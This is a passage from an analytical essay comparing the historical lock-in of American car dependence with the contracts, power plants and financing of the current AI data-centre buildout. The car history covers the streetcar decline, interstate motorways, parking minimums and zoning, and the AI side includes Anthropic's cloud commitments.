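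The jury acquitted the companies of conspiring to gain control of transit companies and restrain competition in sales to them, but convicted them of conspiring to monopolise the sale of supplies to the systems in the group. Bianco (1998) points out in *Kennedy, 60 Minutes, and Roger Rabbit* that neither count accused anyone of trying to destroy public transport. General Motors paid a fine of $5,000 and its treasurer paid one dollar. The jury never had to decide whether General Motors killed the streetcar, so people who say a court convicted the company of that are wrong, but the acquittal doesn't clear it either.

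The share prices give some idea of the suppliers' motive. A letter from National to Phillips describes shares sold at $50 when they were thinly traded at about $40. If the suppliers paid that premium on the whole $9 million, they overpaid by about $1.8 million, or about 5 percent of the more than $37 million of goods they sold the group between 1937 and 1947. That would be a reasonable price for a customer committed to buying from them, so the deal could have made sense even to a tyre company that didn't care what happened to streetcars. General Motors also sold cars, so it could have had a second motive, but we can't tell from the prices whether it did. Some AI suppliers now invest in their own customers, and there too an exclusive deal would not by itself show a plan to eliminate the alternatives.

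### Why the streetcars closed

Bradford Snell, a lawyer on the staff of a Senate antitrust subcommittee, alleged the second motive in 1974. In the report that Bianco quotes, Snell held General Motors and National responsible for destroying more than 100 electric rail systems in 45 cities. He said they wanted to replace streetcars with buses so unpleasant that riders would give up and buy cars.

The dates are a serious problem for this theory. Streetcar ridership peaked at 13.8 billion trips in 1920 and had fallen to 11.8 billion by 1929, according to *General Motors and the Demise of Streetcars* (Slater, 1997). By 1937, the year before National's suppliers began investing in it, half the American cities with public transport had only buses. General Motors had backed conversions earlier in the decade through a subsidiary, starting with Kalamazoo and Saginaw in Michigan and Springfield in Ohio,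 but a few small cities hardly change the national picture. Slater is a businessman who argues against public spending on rail and sits on an advisory board of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, but his dates come mostly from the trade press of the time.

The firms accused of replacing streetcars with buses also reached too few transit systems to explain the streetcar's decline. The historian Robert Post notes in American Heritage's *The Myth Behind the Streetcar's Revival* that they reached about 60 of some 600 systems. Nearly all the others also switched to buses. The country had 27,000 streetcars in 1940 and 1,300 in 1970.

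Streetcar companies had been in trouble for other reasons. Most charged a flat fare that they could not easily change, so a passenger from a distant suburb paid the same as someone going a few blocks. They also had to pave the streets they ran on. When a city ordered repaving, or the rails wore out, the company had to choose between spending heavily on a line that was losing riders and buying buses. In 1923 the Los Angeles utilities board estimated that upkeep, power and depreciation took four cents of every five-cent streetcar fare.

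Bianco adds that transit companies' franchises, their contracts to operate in cities, required them to serve routes with few riders and pay for modernisation. City officials assumed that better service would bring back riders and profits, but families used their cars for outings and shops moved out of the centre. The companies lost off-peak passengers but still needed enough vehicles for the two rush hours, and they collected too few fares in between.

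Well before the Los Angeles ordinance, the established streetcar companies had also lobbied for rules that favoured them. In 1915 they faced competition from some 62,000 jitneys, mostly ordinary cars that picked up passengers for a nickel. The companies demanded that the authorities act, and cities imposed costly insurance bonds, minimum hours and restrictions on routes. By the end of 1916 only 6,000 jitneys were left. New Jersey was more lenient, and in 1922 it had 27 percent of the nation's buses with 3 percent of its people. Slater concludes that regulation delayed the bus elsewhere, which is plausible.

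Los Angeles, Snell's main example, fits the theory badly. *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession* (Bottles, 1987) says the managers of the Los Angeles Railway decided in 1940 to replace nearly all its streetcars, four years before a National subsidiary bought the company. The public had complained for decades about crowding, missing cross-town lines and bribes to elected officials. National never owned the city's other network, the Pacific Electric, and a public authority closed that network's last line in 1961.

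Snell still has defenders. A reply to Post in American Heritage reports that the Justice Department officials Snell interviewed had no doubt that General Motors and its partners meant to destroy the street railways. It also argues that ridership fell faster from its wartime peak where buses replaced streetcars. The officials knew the evidence, but their opinion is weaker proof than a document stating the aim would be. The ridership claim is hard to assess because companies tended to put buses on their weakest routes first. Ridership rose in at least one place, Manhattan, where Slater reports a 62 percent increase in a year after a General Motors affiliate took over ten routes in 1936 and put on buses.

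A narrower charge is more convincing. The transit analyst David Jones, whose work Bianco discusses, argues that General Motors wanted a market for its diesel bus, which only seven operators were willing to try in its first year. National gave it that market and shut out two good electric rivals: the trolleybus, which drew power from overhead wires but needed no rails, and a fast, light streetcar that the industry had developed by 1935. Some routes probably ended up with diesel buses when trolleybuses would have been cheaper to run. That was a real loss, but it differs from car dependence because people on a diesel bus are still using public transport.

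Bianco concludes that failures of public policy deserve at least as much blame for the streetcars' decline as the bus industry. The evidence about fares, franchises and dates suggests that this is, if anything, generous to Snell. The industry may have hurt streetcars more by adding traffic to the streets than by buying shares in streetcar companies. Planetizen reports Norton's argument that growing motor traffic obstructed streetcars and helped bankrupt them. Rules that sped up cars drew more of them onto streets with tracks. Nobody seems to have measured how much this harmed streetcars, and streetcar owners had backed the Los Angeles commission that proposed the rules.

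### The case that people simply wanted cars

The price of a Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to $269 in 1923. As incomes grew, car ownership in the United States rose from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929. Car owners could leave when they wanted and go to places that had no tracks. Several years before the big campaigns against jaywalking, people were already choosing jitneys, which were ordinary cars, over streetcars for a faster ride.

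Los Angeles is the best example, because the demand for cars there clearly came before the ordinance. *Autos, Transit and the Sprawl of Los Angeles* (Wachs, 1984) shows that streetcars had spread the city out by 1910. The lines rarely made money, but landowners built them to sell house plots along the routes, and well-off newcomers from the Midwest wanted detached houses with gardens. The mild, dry weather suited early cars, most of which had no roof. By the end of 1919 the city had about one car for every nine people, the highest rate of any major American city. Vehicle registrations quadrupled between 1914 and 1922, according to Metro Library's *The rise of cars in Los Angeles*.

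The Los Angeles council banned downtown parking in 1920 but dropped the ban after heavy public protest and pressure from business, according to Bottles. Planners and politicians also came to support the car. During the 1920s the city adopted a large highway programme, while a plan for regional rapid transit failed. McClintock's ordinance came after the city had largely committed to cars.

Britain went through a similar change without General Motors running its buses. According to Slater, British operators closed 18 street railways by 1930 and another 39 by the end of the decade. Britain has also never had a general law against jaywalking, yet cars still took over its streets. So neither the American bus deals nor the American pedestrian rules were necessary for cars to spread.

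All this makes it very likely that most American households would have bought a car eventually, whatever motordom did. But demand is a less convincing explanation of car dependence. Someone who buys a car compares it with the bus on the streets as they are. The purchase also affects whether a neighbour's child can play outside and whether the bus will still run in twenty years, but the buyer isn't choosing those outcomes. Most of the danger also fell on people other than the driver. If the rules had held drivers to ten miles an hour or made them pay for every injury, they would have wanted cars less. Demand therefore resulted partly from the rules it is supposed to explain.

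Los Angeles was also unusual. Norton writes in Planetizen that in most cities in 1924, most people who could afford a car weren't buying one, since they had streetcars and could walk. Cheap land, higher incomes and federal money for motorways explain some of the gap between how much Americans drive and how much people in other rich countries do. The historian Nicholas Dagen Bloom, in Common Edge's *Why Mass Transit in America Disappeared*, counts company collusion as only one of several reasons why the country chose the car. Bloom argues in Governing that political leaders and voters declined to pay for public transport at several moments of crisis. Car companies didn't make that decision for them, and they could have chosen differently.

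### Caused or hardened

Car companies may have caused car dependence, meaning it would not have happened without them, or they may have made it harder to reverse when it was already developing. Much of the dispute over General Motors comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the other.

National and its backers reached about a tenth of American transit systems, so they could not have directly caused more than about a tenth of the streetcar conversions. Even that figure assumes that all of those systems would otherwise have kept their streetcars, which is most unlikely given how many independent systems dropped theirs. The share of passengers affected could be higher, because the group included Los Angeles. The deals also made the conversions harder to reverse. The contracts kept the systems from buying electric vehicles for ten years, and once a city had torn up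 its tracks and sold its power equipment, bringing streetcars back meant building a railway from scratch.

The evidence that the industry shaped car dependence is stronger for traffic law, because records show who wrote it. Still, studying ordinances alone can't establish how much less Americans would drive under a different code. Cities would probably have restricted pedestrians anyway as traffic grew, but they might have done so later and in more varied ways, with lower speeds in some places and more room for children in others. The industry's campaign made that variety less likely, and it is reasonable to hold the industry responsible for much of the uniformity.

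Here too, the later entrenchment of the rules may matter more than the original campaign for them. Before 1925, drivers took priority largely through speed and nerve, and a single judge could rule against them. Once cities and states had written the model ordinance into their codes, a pedestrian who wanted the old right back had to persuade a council or a legislature. By then, engineers and police forces had learned their jobs under the new rules, and drivers had bought cars expecting those rules to last.

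The first premise is therefore only partly true. Early car interests shaped the rules of the street, but they did not create the demand for cars, and they were not the only cause of the streetcars' demise. For AI, the Los Angeles ordinance is a more useful precedent than National City Lines. If a company with a stake in the outcome drafts a model law or technical code while governments have few experts of their own, that law or code could outlast both the company and the product it was written for.

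## How long roads, data centres and power plants bind

Roads and data centres can bind people for longer than their original parts last. Unlike laws, which stay in force until somebody repeals them, they wear out. A motorway surface needs replacing after about twenty years, and a computer chip much sooner. But by the time the surface wears out, people have bought houses and opened warehouses near the exits, and the highway department lays a new one because they depend on it. An asset's durability is therefore its own life plus the life of whatever others have built around it. Economists have measured some of this added durability for America's interstate motorways.

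### What the interstates did to city centres

Between 1950 and 1990 the population of America's large metropolitan areas grew by 72 percent, while their central cities, within their 1950 boundaries, lost 17 percent. Cities with more motorways tended to lose more people. That doesn't prove the motorways caused the losses, because states may have built them where people were already moving out.

*Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) avoided this problem by using a 1947 federal map of planned routes. Planners drew the map to link distant cities and serve national defence, and the 1944 act behind it did not mention local commuting. Cities that happened to lie near other big cities got more routes. Baum-Snow studied 139 metropolitan areas and counted "rays", or motorways from the business centre to the suburbs, so a motorway straight through a city counts as two. Allowing for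 differences such as city size, each planned ray led to about half a ray being built. The main estimates use only the construction that the map predicts.

Each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9 percent, so a motorway straight through, which counts as two rays, reduced it by about 18 percent. Baum-Snow estimates that the central cities would have grown by 8 percent without the interstates. The 9 percent is a middle figure, since a plain comparison of cities gives about 6 and some of the map-based estimates give 12 or more. In support of the method, the 1947 map does not predict which cities lost people between 1910 and 1950, as it probably would if planners had favoured cities that were already emptying.

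Even so, motorways account for only about a third of the central cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers have found that race, crime and school desegregation also led people to leave.

The timing matters more for the comparison with AI. Baum-Snow found that the effect of each ray from 1950 to 1970 was about half as large as over the full forty years. Nearly three-quarters of the metropolitan mileage was open by 1970, but households move slowly and houses last a long time. An official reviewing the programme in 1970 would have seen only about half of each ray's eventual effect. In Austin, Texas, Interstate 35 opened in the 1950s, and nearly all the new housing of the next few decades went up along it, to the north and south.

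Motorways also made some central neighbourhoods worse places to live, partly by cutting them in two. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) uses a model fitted to Chicago and attributes a third of the motorways' effect on central-city decline to this loss of quality of life. Jobs also moved out of central cities, whose share of metropolitan jobs fell from half in 1950 to less than a third in 1990. However, *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies* (Baum-Snow, 2011) found that motorways moved homes outwards more than they moved jobs.

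### Traffic that grows with the road

New motorway lanes seldom stay empty, so it is hard to see when a city has built too many. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They found that when a city adds 10 percent more interstate lanes, driving rises by about 10 percent and congestion stays about the same.

Because busy cities may build more roads, Duranton and Turner also predicted each city's roads from three old maps, which showed explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railway lines in 1898, and an early plan of the interstates, and the result held. The additional traffic came from residents driving more, commercial vehicles such as lorries, and people moving to cities with good roads, with little diverted from other roads. They also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving, presumably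 because other drivers soon fill any road space that bus passengers leave.

However, new lanes explain only a small part of the growth in American traffic. In the average metropolitan area, interstate lanes increased by 12 percent over those twenty years while interstate traffic doubled. If traffic grows in proportion to lanes, the new lanes account for about 12 percentage points of that increase, and population and other changes must account for the rest. The extra trips are also worth something to the people who make them. The link between lanes and traffic matters for lock-in because a full road looks necessary. Once people have arranged their lives around the new lanes, a traffic count can't show whether they would have missed those lanes had they never been built.

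Computing capacity may behave the same way, since people find more uses for it as it gets cheaper. If so, busy data centres will be weak evidence that companies built the right number of them.

### What a gigawatt costs

Companies measure large data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus of that size costs about $41 billion. The breakdown for a smaller one, of 200 megawatts, is as follows:

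- Chips, servers and other IT equipment: $5.6 billion, or about two-thirds.
- The building: $2.2 billion.
- Additional power infrastructure: $0.4 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States by 2032 and to have started on another 118. That would cost about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6 percent of national income a year, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification, motorways or telecommunications during their booms. The projection is based on a pipeline of projects, some of which will fail for lack of power, money or local consent. But much of the spending is already under way. Capital spending by five large technology companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026.

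Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). This includes $1.3 trillion for leases that have yet to begin, some of them lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion for other orders. The total is rough, because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money isn't for data centres. The lease commitments are growing quickly. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put them at $1.09 trillion for the same five companies less than three months earlier.

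### Chips go first

The parts of an AI campus last for very different lengths of time. This table's figures for equipment, buildings and plants are conventional accounting and engineering estimates, and the others are typical or actual contract lengths.

| Layer | Expected life or term | Who could use it next |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About 5 to 6 years | Anyone who will rent older chips |
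| Buildings | 20 to 40 years | Another AI firm, after refitting |
| Grid connections | 40 years or more | Any large user of electricity on the site |
| Gas plants | 30 to 40 years | The public grid, if the plant has a connection |
| Data centre leases | Often 5 years, but up to 30 | A new tenant |
| Power contracts | Often 10 to 20 years | Another buyer, if the contract allows resale |

Chip lifespan is the least certain figure. Within a few years, a much better chip can make an old one not worth the electricity it uses, but even old chips earn money when computing is scarce.

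Lease terms vary because landlords and tenants disagree about who should bear that risk. Tenants now often sign for five years, where 10 to 15 used to be normal, according to an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's reported in GlobeSt (2026). Oracle's new leases, by contrast, run for 15 to 19 years, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), and the company has warned that the leases may not match its contracts with customers.

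A short lease can also come with a long commitment. Meta will lease Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves before then, it has promised to make up the bondholders' losses, as 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026) explains, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. Leaving after four years could therefore be expensive.

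Some debts will outlast everything on the site. Technology companies have issued bonds for 30 and 40 years, and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That bond obliges Alphabet to pay interest, but not to run data centres. If a borrower fails, a court can write down the debt while the building and the power plant remain, so the plant is the longer commitment for people who live nearby.

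The short life of chips seems to weaken the comparison with roads. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion for IT equipment and $13 billion for everything else. If the equipment lasts six years and its price doesn't change, an owner who keeps the site for 30 years will buy it five times, for $140 billion. The long-lived parts then make up less than a tenth of the total cost, and every six years the owner can decide not to continue.

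But motoring works like this too. Americans spend far more on cars and fuel than their governments spend on roads. Households could give up driving when their cars wear out, but hardly any do, because the roads and the long distances are still there. A data centre owner with an empty building and a gigawatt of power has a similar reason to buy more chips, but has more freedom to choose a different supplier.

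### How many gas plants will companies build?

Of everything being built for AI, power plants most clearly affect people who don't use it. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, written for the research group Global Energy Monitor, Martos (2026) counts 189 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for American data centres. That total nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and is half of all the gas-fired capacity under development in the country. Building all the gas plants under development nationwide, not just those for data centres, would cost over $647 billion and increase existing gas-fired capacity by about two-thirds.

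Companies will probably build much less than that. Only 16.9 of the 189 gigawatts were under construction in mid-2026. Nearly a quarter of the data centre projects had no start date, and more than half had no named supplier for their turbines or engines. Gas turbine manufacturers have orders for years ahead. At about the same time, the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 126 gigawatts of on-site gas, according to Fortune (2026), which also calls some of the projects phantoms. Rives and Dlin (2026) reported that American plans for new fossil fuel plants lost momentum in the second quarter.

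Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview, quoted by Human Progress, estimates that about 30 percent of proposed American gas projects have reached operation. At that rate, the data centre proposals would produce about 57 gigawatts. The rate may not hold for these projects, because AI companies have more money than most developers and are in more of a hurry. Even if most of the proposed plants are never built, 57 gigawatts of plants that can run into the 2060s would be a large commitment.

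The shortage of turbines is also changing what companies build. Nearly a quarter of the gas capacity planned for data centres now consists of engines, which manufacturers can supply much sooner. Engines and simple turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer for steady use. A company in a hurry may therefore leave behind a less efficient plant than it would have built with more time. But engines are smaller, so they are easier to sell and move.

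### Who could reuse the site

An old data centre may not suit its next tenant. Ordinary server racks drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks draw well over 100 and often need liquid cooling. Many existing buildings can't take them without extensive refitting, and today's AI buildings could have the same problem with the next generation of chips. A bank or hospital that wants ordinary computing also has little use for so much power in one room.

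The power supply is easier to reuse. A site with a high-voltage connection is valuable to any AI company, because access to power now matters as much to the industry's expansion as better chips. The site could also suit a factory. If the data centre closes, a gas plant with a grid connection can supply homes instead. But some companies build plants on their own side of the electricity meter, where they don't need approval from the utility or the grid operator. A plant with no line to the public grid can serve only the site next to it, so its owner has a strong incentive to find another data centre to put there.

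Reuse therefore reduces the waste if one company has misjudged demand, but it also keeps the site in the same line of business. A data centre site with spare power would probably attract another data centre, much as Livonia's strip kept attracting factories after the General Motors plant had gone.

The companies best placed to reuse computing capacity already own most of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use chips that a customer gives up for their own work or rent them to another customer. Meta, which built mainly for itself, also plans to rent out AI compute, Morales reports in Tom's Hardware. An AI developer that has only promised to buy capacity has fewer ways to recover its money.

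### Suppliers who fund their customers

In supplier finance, a company gives or lends money to a customer, who then buys its products. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the AI developer Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. At the same time, Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft's data centres run largely on Nvidia chips, so both investors could expect some of their money back as sales.

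Anthropic published the terms of its main deals when it filed to go public in the autumn of 2026. The table compares three of them, using figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| | Google | Amazon | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending | At least $121.3 billion | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
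| Term | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Into 2029 |
| Supplier's investment in 2026 | $10 billion, and up to $20 billion more | $5 billion, and up to $15 billion more | None disclosed with the deal |
| Anthropic's way out | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Google's further investment depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's comes in steps of $5 billion as Amazon and Anthropic reach targets for computing capacity. Google has agreed to limit its stake to 14.99 percent and Amazon to 12 percent, though each can waive its own limit.

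The chip designer Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent on chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is 9 percent, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. A debt at that rate doubles in about eight years, which is probably longer than the chips will last.

Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon resemble those between National City Lines, a bus company, and the suppliers that financed it, including General Motors. Those suppliers invested about 24 cents for every dollar of goods they sold to the group. If Google provides all the money it has offered, it will have invested about 25 cents for every dollar of Anthropic's minimum spending, and Amazon about 18 cents, excluding their earlier investments. The contracts are also similar in length, at seven to ten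 years for Anthropic and ten for National City Lines.

But the differences matter more. National's contracts were exclusive, while Anthropic buys from several rival suppliers. It has also spent years on software that spreads its work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). No supplier has shut out the others, although Amazon's targets give Anthropic a reason to buy more capacity from Amazon.

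Anthropic is also much richer than National was, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It has started to lease its own data centres, partly to depend less on competitors. When a developer moves from Google's chips to Nvidia's, Google's chips stay in place for others to use, whereas a city that tore up its tracks had none to go back to.

These contracts bind Anthropic far more tightly than Anthropic binds its own customers. Its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by a November amendment and ran to 2045, with about half due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave at short notice. In June they had promised about $10.8 billion of future business, little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's own obligations.

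A company in that position has a strong reason to lock in its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic now offers large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending and no right to cancel. AI companies with bills due into the 2040s may also be tempted to seek legal protection from cheaper rivals, as the streetcar companies did against the jitneys. So far, the contracts are better evidence of this motive than of any campaign for protection.

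### The case for building too much

Some investors and historians of technology are not very worried about lock-in, because earlier booms left useful infrastructure behind. American telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed. Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million. The price of moving data fell steeply, and newcomers such as YouTube could then send video to millions of people over networks whose builders had lost their money. On this view, overbuilding by the early AI leaders would make lock-in less likely, because a crash would loosen their hold.

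A crash could free a lot of capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the large cloud companies hold, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. If either cut its spending sharply, the cloud companies would have to find other customers, and universities and small developers could probably rent chips cheaply for a few years.

Unlike chips, though, fibre lasts for decades, and engineers have repeatedly increased its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Two-thirds of the money in an AI campus goes into equipment that may be obsolete before bankruptcy proceedings end. If a newcomer got a one-gigawatt site with worn-out chips for free after a crash, it would save $13 billion but still need $28 billion for new chips. Few companies can raise that much, and most that can are already among the leaders.

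Overbuilding is therefore likely to weaken particular AI firms more than it weakens the commitment to large data centres. Cheap sites and spare power would attract new uses, much as new lanes attract traffic. That would be good if the new uses were worth having, but worse for a town that had accepted a gas plant on the understanding that demand already existed.

### Answers to the four questions

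1. **How long does it last?** An urban motorway lasts as long as governments keep repairing it. In an AI campus the chips last about six years and the contracts mostly five to twenty, while the building, the grid connection and any gas plant last for decades.
2. **What do others build around it?** This is where data centres differ most from roads. Millions of Americans chose a house because of a motorway, but hardly anyone moves house to be near a data centre, and its users can be a thousand miles away. What grows around it is mostly power plants, transmission lines and a town's reliance on the tax revenue. The software and working habits that depend on AI could move to another site.
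3. **Who must agree to undo it?** Removing a motorway usually takes a city, a state and the federal government. San Francisco's voters refused in 1986 to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, and the city pulled it down only after an earthquake had damaged it. A company can close a data centre without asking anyone except perhaps its lenders and its landlord. A gas plant is harder to close once the public grid relies on it.
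4. **How fast does the cost of leaving grow?** For motorways it kept growing for decades after the roads opened, as people went on moving. For a data centre it jumps when construction begins and falls each time the chips wear out. Gas plants offer no such regular chance to stop, so the cheap time to reconsider them is before anyone breaks ground. In mid-2026 that was still possible for about nine-tenths of the gas capacity planned for American data centres.

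## Rules that make non-users pay: parking, zoning and electricity

A supermarket with a free parking lot recovers the cost through its prices, so customers who came by bus help pay for it. A rival could have charged less by not building a lot, but after the Second World War the zoning codes in most American cities required a minimum number of spaces. Rules like this make people who don't use a technology help provide for it. They also make the technology cheaper for its users and the alternatives more expensive or less convenient. More people then use the technology, which makes the rule look sensible.

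*Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill, 2020) calls this a subsidy even though the government pays nobody, and compares it with a cap on malpractice damages, which makes it cheaper to practise medicine. Shill, a law professor, finds rules that favour drivers in traffic law, land use, tax, insurance, environmental regulation and accident law. He says people without cars are "conscripted into underwriting driving" and overpay for everything from groceries to commuting.

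### How a city sets a parking minimum

Columbus, Ohio, began requiring parking at apartment buildings in 1923, and Fresno, California, extended the idea to hospitals and hotels in 1939. In 1946 only 17 percent of 76 cities in one survey had parking requirements. Five years later 71 percent had them or were adopting them. Donald Shoup, an urban planner at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected this history in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005), the best-known attack on parking requirements.

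Parking requirements set the number of spaces in proportion to something a planner can read off a drawing, such as floor area, apartments or hospital beds. For offices, a common ratio is four spaces per 1,000 square feet. A space takes up about 330 square feet, including its share of the aisles, so a 50,000-square-foot office needs 200 spaces covering 66,000 square feet, more than the office itself. If the developer puts them in a garage at, say, $30,000 a space, they cost $6 million. If a quarter of the staff come by bus, $1.5 million of that pays for spaces they don't use.

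Oakland, California, began to require one parking space per apartment in 1961. The construction cost of an apartment then rose by 18 percent, and the number of apartments per acre fell by 30 percent. These figures come from a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the market may explain part of the difference. Because the rule counted apartments and not bedrooms, developers built fewer, larger apartments. *Hidden Costs and Deadweight Losses* (C. J. Gabbe and Gregory Pierce, 2017) estimates that a garage space adds about $1,700 a year, or 17 percent, to an American tenant's rent. Tenants without cars often pay this too, because landlords rent out the apartment and the space together.

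Shoup mainly criticised the data behind the ratios. Planners often copied a neighbouring city's ratios or looked up a figure in *Parking Generation*, a manual from the Institute of Transportation Engineers. Half of the 101 rates in the 1987 edition came from four or fewer surveys, and 22 percent came from a single survey. For fast-food restaurants with a drive-in window, the manual gave 9.95 spaces per 1,000 square feet, based on surveys of 18 sites. Yet floor area explained less than 4 percent of the variation in how many cars were parked at those sites.

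The surveyors also tended to count cars at the busiest hour, at suburban sites where parking was free and buses were rare. Cities that adopted the results required enough parking for everyone who would drive if parking were free. New buildings then supplied that free parking, people drove to them, and surveyors again found high demand. Planners can misread a full motorway in the same way.

A parking minimum has no effect where developers would have built as many spaces anyway, as they probably would have along much of Livonia's Plymouth Road. It matters most in older districts, where land is expensive and some customers arrive on foot. Residents and shopkeepers who wanted to keep strangers' cars off their kerb had reason to ask for minimums even without car companies pushing for them. Some cities have since repealed their minimums, so researchers can see what developers build without them.

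### Homes here, shops there

Single-use zoning divides a city into districts and allows only certain kinds of building in each. Los Angeles adopted five kinds of district in 1921: single-family homes, multi-family homes, commerce, limited industry and unrestricted. The Supreme Court upheld the general practice in 1926, and codes became much more detailed after World War II.

Zoning burdens people without cars in two ways. If it bans shops on residential streets, the nearest shop may be too far to walk to. If it allows only detached houses on large plots, few people live near any bus stop. A stop that attracts riders from within 400 metres serves an area of about half a square kilometre. That area holds 3,000 potential riders at a density of 6,000 people per square kilometre, but only 500 at a density of 1,000. In the less dense area, the bus company will run fewer buses or none.

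The economist William Fischel has argued that American zoning spread when it did because of lorries and buses. Streetcar suburbs had needed no law to keep factories out, since a factory could not easily move its goods by streetcar. In his account, once lorries let industry move to cheap land anywhere and buses brought poorer newcomers, homeowners demanded zoning as legal protection.

Shill writes that the country's attachment to the car began with a mix of policy and popular preferences, and that law, whose role he calls "not primary", then cemented it. He also says that nobody has rigorously calculated the indirect costs of driving. His survey is strong evidence of how many rules favour drivers, including the speed limits and street designs that engineers' manuals shape, but it doesn't estimate how much less Americans would drive without them. It therefore better supports the claim that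 rules hardened car dependence than the claim that they caused it.

### The vanished streetcars of Los Angeles

*Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2019) provides the best measurement of how long a pattern of land use can outlive the transport that produced it. Streetcars dominated travel in Los Angeles County from the 1890s to the early 1910s, and the last one ran in 1963. Brooks and Lutz describe their main findings in *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods* (Zócalo Public Square). They measured the distance from each of the county's 2.3 million properties to the nearest former streetcar line and compared it with the neighbourhood's population density. Places within half a kilometre of a former line are more than twice as dense as places two kilometres away, because they have more homes on the land rather than more people in each home.

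Close to the old routes, density rose from a little over 3,000 people per square kilometre in 1940 to just under 6,000 in 2010. It rose by about as much 2.7 kilometres away, so the gap stayed at about 3,000. On these figures, the more distant land had few residents in 1940 and almost 3,000 per square kilometre in 2010, so density near the routes went from many times that of the distant land to about double.

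Brooks and Lutz tested several explanations:

- **Better sites.** The streetcar companies may have picked places that would have filled up anyway. Features of the location, such as the distance to a major road or a modern transit stop, account for only about a third of the pattern.
- **Old buildings.** Apartment blocks from the streetcar era may simply still be standing. But new buildings near the routes pack in as many homes as old ones do.
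- **Zoning.** Residential zoning near the routes allows 25 percent more homes, and the land there is 40 percent more likely to have non-residential zoning. Once Brooks and Lutz allow for zoning, the difference in density disappears.
- **Clustering.** Shops and cafés do better near many customers, and people like to live near shops and cafés.

Zoning thus explains nearly all of the association statistically, but it may not have caused the density. If developers can build only what the code allows, generous zoning near the old routes produces apartments there. But if the council loosens the zoning whenever enough people want apartments, the zoning map reflects demand. Controlling for zoning would then remove the difference in density just as completely, even if the rules had never stopped anyone from building.

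The city's 1922 zoning map already allowed more construction near the streetcars, but planners were recording an existing pattern, so the map doesn't settle the matter. About 30 percent of properties have changed designation since, two-thirds of them to a stricter one. These changes would make a good test if they had loosened the rules near some old routes and tightened them near others for reasons unrelated to demand, but they bear no relation to distance from the routes. In their published article, Brooks and Lutz conclude that regulation and clustering reinforce each other, which fits all their findings.

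The pattern of density that survived in Los Angeles predates the car, which took over nearly all travel without evening out that density. This is good evidence that the results of an old choice can outlast its conditions, but it fits poorly with the view that motordom remade the American city from scratch. It also means that zoning has no built-in bias towards cars, since zoning preserved dense streets near the streetcars as well as empty ones elsewhere.

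New railways may not increase density the way streetcars did. According to the UCLA Lewis Center (2019), density in Los Angeles County still follows the old streetcar stops more closely than the modern transit system, and zoning is stricter than it was in earlier transit eras. In 1905 a streetcar company could sell plots beside its tracks to anyone who wanted to build apartments, but a transit agency today may open a station where zoning forbids them.

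### How a data centre gets onto a household's bill

The closest parallel in AI is the electricity bill. A household that never uses AI buys power from the same utility as the data centre down the road, and state regulators decide how the two share the costs. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review that Google's charitable arm helped to fund, explain the traditional method. The regulator adds up what the utility may collect in a year:

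Allowed revenue = (rate of return × depreciated value of plants and wires) + running costs and taxes

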